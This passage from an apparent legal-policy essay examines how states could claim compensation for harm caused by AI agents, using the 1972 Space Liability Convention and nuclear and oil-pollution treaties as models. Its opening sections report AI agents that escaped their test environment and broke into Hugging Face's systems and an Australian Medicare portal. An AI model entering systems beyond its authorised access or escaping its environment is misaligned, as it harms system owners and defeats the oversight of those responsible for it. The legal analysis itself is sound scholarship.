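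Hugging Face did not behave much like a claimant. It reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Bada (2026) reported in *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome* that Delangue asked OpenAI for the complete logs and for $100 million of computing power for the wider AI community. A government might have struggled to fit that request into a diplomatic claim for damage.

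California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

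The Attorney General is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits, the return of any money it obtained improperly, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. None of this is damages for the people whose computers the agents entered, so a foreign victim would gain mostly information from the case.

That information could matter a great deal in a later claim against the United States. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but publicly disclosed 27. California's authorities count as part of the United States for the purposes of state responsibility. A country injured in 2027 could therefore argue that American officials knew about the danger by November 2026 at the latest. The United States could answer that one of its states had sued over it, which is some evidence of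 diligence.

### Australia's response

The Hugging Face complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government databases, and one of those cases is a much closer match for State B. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days later.

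Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed Australia's "extreme concern" and complained about the delay (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that he also raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and that three other government systems may have been affected. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and conceded that it should have notified the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

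Neither Australia nor any other government appears to have presented a claim to the United States over these break-ins. Australia would not have had to exhaust local remedies first, because the agent entered the government's own system. But its provable loss was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal information, and the government mainly had to investigate, close the portal and move the data. Australia would also have had to show that American officials should have acted before 19 June, almost a month before Hugging Face announced its own break-in. Finally, the United States does not accept the International Court's general jurisdiction, although Australia does.

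Australia's government chose to change its own law. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. It is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the plans also include a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. The contents page of *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), lists sections on criminal offences, regulation and cooperation with AI firms, but none on a claim against the host state.

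Dealing with the company was also probably quicker than diplomacy would have been. Australian officials received a technical briefing from OpenAI within two weeks of its email, while Canada waited four months for the Soviet Union's most useful answers about Cosmos 954. The Soviet government had built the satellite and knew what was in it. After an AI accident, the host government may know little more than the injured state and have to ask the company.

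An apology and new legislation were a reasonable response to a breach that injured nobody. They would not be enough for State B, which has 40 bereaved families and €2 billion in losses. Its government would probably still start with the company, but it would have stronger reasons to also present a claim to State A, if only to press State A to help with compensation. State A would be free to refuse to pay and to refuse to let a judge decide the claim.

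## What the space record predicts for an AI claims treaty

Suppose states had copied the 1972 procedure into a treaty on AI harm before the attack on State B's hospitals, with the host state in the launching State's place. State B could then claim compensation from State A, the host state, without showing that State A had broken any rule. State B would face the same deadlines and the same non-binding award as a country hit by falling space debris.

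### Proposals so far

In the nearest academic proposal, *International Cybertorts*, Crootof (2018) argues that states should pay for significant harm that their cyber operations cause abroad, even if the operations were lawful, and describes the 1972 Convention as the strongest statement of state liability. The paper's main examples are government attacks, such as North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. But the underlying principle covers harmful activities within a state's "jurisdiction or control", which could include a private company's AI agents.

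Crootof also wants a new international body to investigate attacks and perhaps order compensation. Crootof thinks a broad cybersecurity treaty is unlikely because governments disagree about what it should prohibit. That disagreement is also a problem for the new body, since the same governments would have to agree to create it.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, deals directly with AI harm that crosses borders. Tran compares how governments have handled vaccine injuries, financial crises and nuclear accidents, and thinks strict liability and shared funds could be useful for AI. The comparison leaves out the space treaty, and Tran does not propose a specific institution. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, proposes changes to the Liability Convention, but for AI on board spacecraft.

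*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An executive council can then demand more monitoring, make the government give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. These measures might stop a dangerous project, but they would not pay for any damage it had caused. The deadlines would still be worth borrowing for a claims treaty.

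Governments in a dispute under the Council of Europe's AI convention can ask the conference of the treaty's parties for help, but only by mutual consent, and the result is not binding, according to the Council's *Explanatory Report* (2024). Under Article 14 of the Council's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), each party was to provide remedies for human rights violations within its own legal system.

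Britain's proposed Manchester Compact does not fill the gap. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and confidence that AI serves the public good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not mention compensation or claims between states. Quick reporting of incidents could still help an injured country find out whose AI system attacked it.

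None of these works applies the Claims Commission to an AI disaster. The six predictions below are therefore inferences from the space record and from other claims between states.

### Claims that governments will not present

Governments that depend on the host state for AI models, chips or military protection will probably choose not to present some valid claims. A treaty that copied Article VIII would allow this. It would also let certain other states claim when the victim's own state does not, but that would rarely help people injured in their own country.

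Suppose State B believes it has a one in four chance of recovering the full €2 billion, so its claim is worth €500 million on average. It also fears that State A will retaliate by restricting its access to AI services, at a cost of €5 billion. If State B puts the chance of retaliation above 10%, claiming costs more than it is worth. A finance ministry that counted only the government's own €300 million would drop the claim if it put that chance above 1.5% (0.25 × 300 ÷ 5,000).

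The evidence supports the direction of this prediction but not a numerical estimate. Neither Mexico nor Australia has presented a claim to the United States, but Australia had lost little.

Factors other than dependence also deter claims. After the Chernobyl reactor spread fallout across Europe in 1986, no government presented a formal claim to the Soviet Union, not even those that relied on the United States for protection. They had no treaty like the Liability Convention to use.

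If dependent governments brought several large claims against their main supplier, that would be evidence against the prediction. A lack of claims would not confirm it, because companies might be paying the victims privately.

### Settlements without an admission

If State B does claim, the case will probably end in a single payment with no admission of liability. State A would have even more reason than the Soviet Union to avoid an admission. If the agents had attacked twelve countries, the other eleven and anyone suing the company at home would cite whatever State A conceded to State B. A lump sum would also spare State B from proving the losses of 3 million people one by one.

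This prediction is fairly strong because, although Cosmos 954 is only one case, governments have settled many other disputes the same way, including the small American claims against Iran. The prediction would look wrong if host states began to sign settlements that accepted liability, or that listed the victims and what each should receive. An AI treaty could require such a list, without requiring an admission of liability, to make it harder for State B's government to keep the victims' money.

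The space record cannot predict how much State A would pay. Canada's settlement equaled 50% of its claim but 21% of its costs. For State B, the first percentage would yield €1 billion and the second about €430 million.

Neither percentage fits State B's case. Nobody died when Cosmos 954 fell, and the two governments could disagree about whether search costs counted as damage. State B lost 40 people and a great deal of trade. Any compensation treaty would surely cover the deaths, but it might not cover the lost trade. State B's finance ministry would therefore be guessing if it used Cosmos 954 to budget for receiving half its claim.

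### Awards that do not bind

The safest of the six predictions is that awards will not bind the United States or China. Neither has declared that it will treat awards under the 1972 Convention as binding, and neither accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction. Under an AI treaty, both would also expect to pay claims more often than they made them, because most of the AI industry is in those two countries.

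States are commonly reluctant to accept a court's jurisdiction before a dispute arises. In 2018, Crootof counted only 72 of the UN's 193 members that accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

Crootof is more hopeful about a specialised tribunal, because governments that fear a broad waiver of immunity might accept a narrow one. Crootof's precedents include the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal and the World Trade Organization (WTO). These two show that the United States will sometimes agree to binding decisions, but it had much to gain from both. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

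Either country would refute the prediction if, when ratifying an AI treaty, it declared awards under the treaty binding on itself, but not if it only agreed to accept one award after a particular disaster.

### Years before anyone is paid

If the agents attack on 1 March 2027, State B presents a fully documented claim the same day, and the other side uses all the time the 1972 timetable allows, a Commission's award would be due within 30 months, by 1 September 2029. If State B also uses its whole year to prepare the claim, the award would be due within 42 months, by 1 September 2030. Canada's negotiated settlement took just over 38 months, which for State B would mean early May 2030.

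State B could save time by claiming within weeks for the hospital costs and the 40 deaths, then adding business losses later. It would then know much sooner whether State A meant to negotiate seriously.

The delay would harm an AI claim more than a space claim. Satellite debris can be stored for three years without changing, but the company would probably have replaced its agents several times by 2030 and might have deleted the old version and its records. A Commission on the 1972 model could not order anyone to preserve them, so an AI treaty should require the host state to make the company keep the system and its logs from the day of the first complaint.

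After State A pays, State B still has to divide the money. The American agency that distributed Iran's lump sum needed almost five years to decide 1,066 awards and close the programme. If State B took as long, its programme would close between mid-2034 and mid-2035. Paying fixed sums for common losses could make the process much shorter, even with 3 million claimants.

The prediction that payment will take years is strong for a disputed claim, because the treaty allows a year for talks before a Commission can be formed. Full payment through the treaty within a year of a serious attack would contradict this prediction. A company might pay some victims within weeks to protect its business, but it could do that without a treaty.

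### Government costs and private losses

State B's government will probably recover a larger share of its costs than private victims will of their losses. The government has invoices for its €300 million. The other €1.7 billion was lost by 3 million people and businesses, an average of about €570 each. Checking those losses at €100 each would cost €300 million.

The definition of damage could widen the difference. If an AI treaty copied the 1972 wording, State A could argue that a shop suffered no damage to property when it missed three days of card payments.

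How State B divides the money also matters. Suppose State A pays €600 million. If State B covers its own costs first, €300 million remains for the private victims, or about 18% of what they lost. If State B and the victims all recover the same share of their losses, each gets 30%. A treaty could require equal shares, and could also let people with serious injuries be paid first.

The evidence is mixed, so this prediction is weaker than the previous three. Canada's settlement covered only government costs, and individual claims made up little more than 1% of Eritrea's award against Ethiopia. But the first Trail smelter payment was almost entirely for private losses, and the UN Compensation Commission gave priority to individuals.

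A few published settlements would be enough to test the prediction if they showed what share private victims and their governments each received. The prediction would be wrong if the victims regularly did as well as the governments.

### The waiver most worth copying

If an AI treaty copied Article XI(1), which waives the requirement to exhaust local remedies, State B's 2.7 million bystanders would no longer depend on an unsettled exception in customary law. The waiver would also cover the 300,000 customers, so nobody would have to examine their terms of service to decide whose claims could proceed.

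Unlike the rest of the procedure, the waiver doesn't depend on the host state's goodwill after an accident. State A would give up its objection when it joined the treaty and could not revive it once another state made a claim. States would also readily accept the clause, because the United States, Russia and China have already accepted it for space objects.

The waiver's legal effect is close to certain, but its practical value is untested, and a state that loses an objection can still refuse to pay. The waiver would matter much less if most bystanders preferred to sue the company and won within a year or two.

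*To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2026) notes that foreigners injured on the ground can choose between international and national law. An AI treaty should preserve that choice for victims. It should also pause its deadline for claims while a victim is in court, so that the deadline does not pass during the lawsuit. The 1972 Convention does not do this.

### Where AI claims could go better

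Canada dealt with a government that owned the satellite and had little reason to fear a Canadian court. State B would also be dealing with a private company, which might have offices, bank accounts or payments due from customers in State B. A court there could seize these assets to satisfy a judgment.

State B could also threaten to close its market. If the company sells €1 billion of services a year there, two years of lost sales would equal the whole claim. If it sells only €20 million a year, leaving would cost it less than paying the claim. A large economy might therefore get a better settlement than Canada did.

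Repeated incidents could also help. The United States made progress with its claim over the Trail smelter partly because the fumes continued. A company that expects its AI agents to cause further damage has a reason to agree on standard payments, and its insurers have a reason to insist on them. State A might prefer a standing arrangement to a new diplomatic dispute every few months.

Most of these advantages come from pressure on the company. They would help State B whether or not it had a treaty with State A, and they might make the treaty claim unnecessary. They would do little for a country that the company's agents could reach but where the company did no business.

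### Where they could go worse

**Disputed causation.** Under absolute liability, State B would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove that the agents caused the loss. Causation is easy to prove when a fuel tank has fallen through a roof, but a hospital's computers might have failed because of the agents, an old fault or an ordinary criminal attack in the same week. Staff might also have switched off healthy machines as a precaution, and State A could refuse to pay for the resulting losses.

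A treaty that required proof of fault would make the case even harder. *Space AI* (2025), an overview of AI in spaceflight, finds that international law does not explain how to judge fault when an accident results from a model's error or unexpected behaviour. The 1972 Convention can apply a fault rule to collisions in orbit because both sides have chosen a dangerous activity. State B's patients made no such choice, which is a good reason to keep absolute liability for harm to them.

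Crootof warns that the accused state may hold the only important evidence and refuse to release it on national security grounds. The injured state may be just as unwilling to let investigators into its networks. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice allowed a claimant to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state controlled the direct evidence. A Claims Commission could do the same, but the accused state might find it easier to ignore an award based on inference.

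**Several host states.** A company in State A might develop the model, a customer in State C might modify it, and a data centre in State D might run it. In Tran's simpler example, a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot's advice harms patients, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

Under the 1972 rule for joint launches, State B could demand the full €2 billion from any of the three countries and leave them to divide the bill. This would benefit State B, but State D could owe the full amount even if it had supplied only electricity and a building. Li raises the same objection for a country that provides only a launch site and is then liable for an autonomous system it did not control.

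Few small countries that hoped to attract data centres would join on those terms. A narrower definition, limited to the developer's country and the country of whoever directed the agents, would provide less protection, but more countries would ratify the treaty. It would also suit cases where a criminal had secretly rented the computers.

### Repairs, and who would still join

Even an AI treaty with no procedure for claiming compensation takes time to gather members. The European Union ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, 20 months after it opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later, the convention had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States has signed, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the treaty, but a signature does not bind a country to a treaty it still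 has to ratify.

Compulsory binding decisions would reduce ratifications the most, because they would probably keep out both the United States and China. Optional declarations accepting decisions as binding, like those under the 1972 Convention, would not reduce ratifications, but only ten countries have made one.

A better compromise would make awards binding unless a country opts out when it joins. The two largest host states would probably opt out, but some smaller ones might accept the default even though they would never have opted in. Governments should settle this at the start because it would be hard to change later. Any amendment to the Council of Europe's convention, for example, takes effect only when every party has accepted it. A separate protocol would be easier, but it would bind only the countries that chose to join it.

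**A prepaid fund.** If AI companies with combined annual sales of €400 billion paid 0.1% of those sales into a fund, it would grow by €400 million a year and could cover State B's loss after five years. Host states might accept this more readily than binding awards, because the companies would pay instead of the states. Some states would still stay out to give their own companies an advantage.

Tran warns against making taxpayers the main guarantors, because companies could then keep the profits of risky work and pass on the losses. High minimum contributions could also exclude poor countries, which may need the protection most. A levy on companies would avoid both problems, but the first large disaster would empty the fund, and the companies would then have to agree to refill it.

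**Letting victims claim directly** is the only repair that fully deals with governments that are afraid to claim. States would find it easier to accept if victims applied to a fund instead of suing State A. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people for vaccine injuries without proof of fault, including people in countries with weak courts. Tran treats these programmes as a possible model for AI, but one that raises the question of why the public should insure a commercial product.

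Direct access would probably deter some injured countries, as well as some host states, from ratifying. A government that lets its people bring their own claims can no longer offer to drop those claims in return for something else.

### The nuclear and oil-pollution model

An AI treaty could also avoid state liability altogether. Crootof notes that the space treaties are unusual because most treaties on cross-border harm make a private operator pay. The company that runs the reactor pays under the nuclear conventions, and the shipowner pays under the oil-pollution conventions.

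| | Space Liability Convention | Paris nuclear convention | Oil-pollution conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Launching State | Reactor operator | Shipowner |
| Who can claim | A government | The victim | The victim |
| Where | Diplomatic channels, then a Commission | Courts of the country where the accident happened | Courts of the country where the damage happened |
| Time limit | One year | 10 years for property, generally 30 for injury | Three years from the damage, and six from the accident |
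| Money in advance | None | Insurance, then public money | Insurance, then a fund paid for by companies that receive oil |

The Paris Convention of 1960 now requires at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from the member countries together. That €1.5 billion would cover three-quarters of State B's loss. The other main nuclear treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1963, lets each country set its own limit.

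The nuclear rule on courts would be bad for State B. If a tribunal decided that the accident had happened where the agents were running, the bereaved families would have to sue in State A, which the waiver of local remedies would have spared them. The oil rule is much better for them because they could sue at home, and State A's courts would generally have to enforce the judgment against the company.

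Choosing who should pay is harder for AI than for a reactor. A reactor has one operator, usually a large company, whereas a small firm might have deployed the agents. Tran doubts that such firms could bear the risk, and thinks it may be nearly impossible to identify the right company in a long chain of developers and users. A treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by making the original developer pay first and letting it recover money from the others. But that would be hard on developers who publish their models and cannot control how people use them.

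Neither the nuclear nor the oil-pollution conventions include every major country. China has stayed outside the Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability, and the United States has never joined the oil-pollution conventions. The two nuclear treaties also operated separately until the late 1980s, so victims in a country under one were not automatically covered for an accident in a country under the other. Rival American and Chinese treaties on AI could leave the same gap in coverage.

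The oil conventions partly solve the problem of missing ratifications. Member states require large oil tankers to carry insurance before entering port, even if the ship's own country has not joined. State B and its neighbours could likewise require insurance from AI companies that want to sell there, without waiting for State A to join. Together they would need enough customers to make the insurance worth buying, and they still could not enforce the requirement against a company that sold nothing in their countries.
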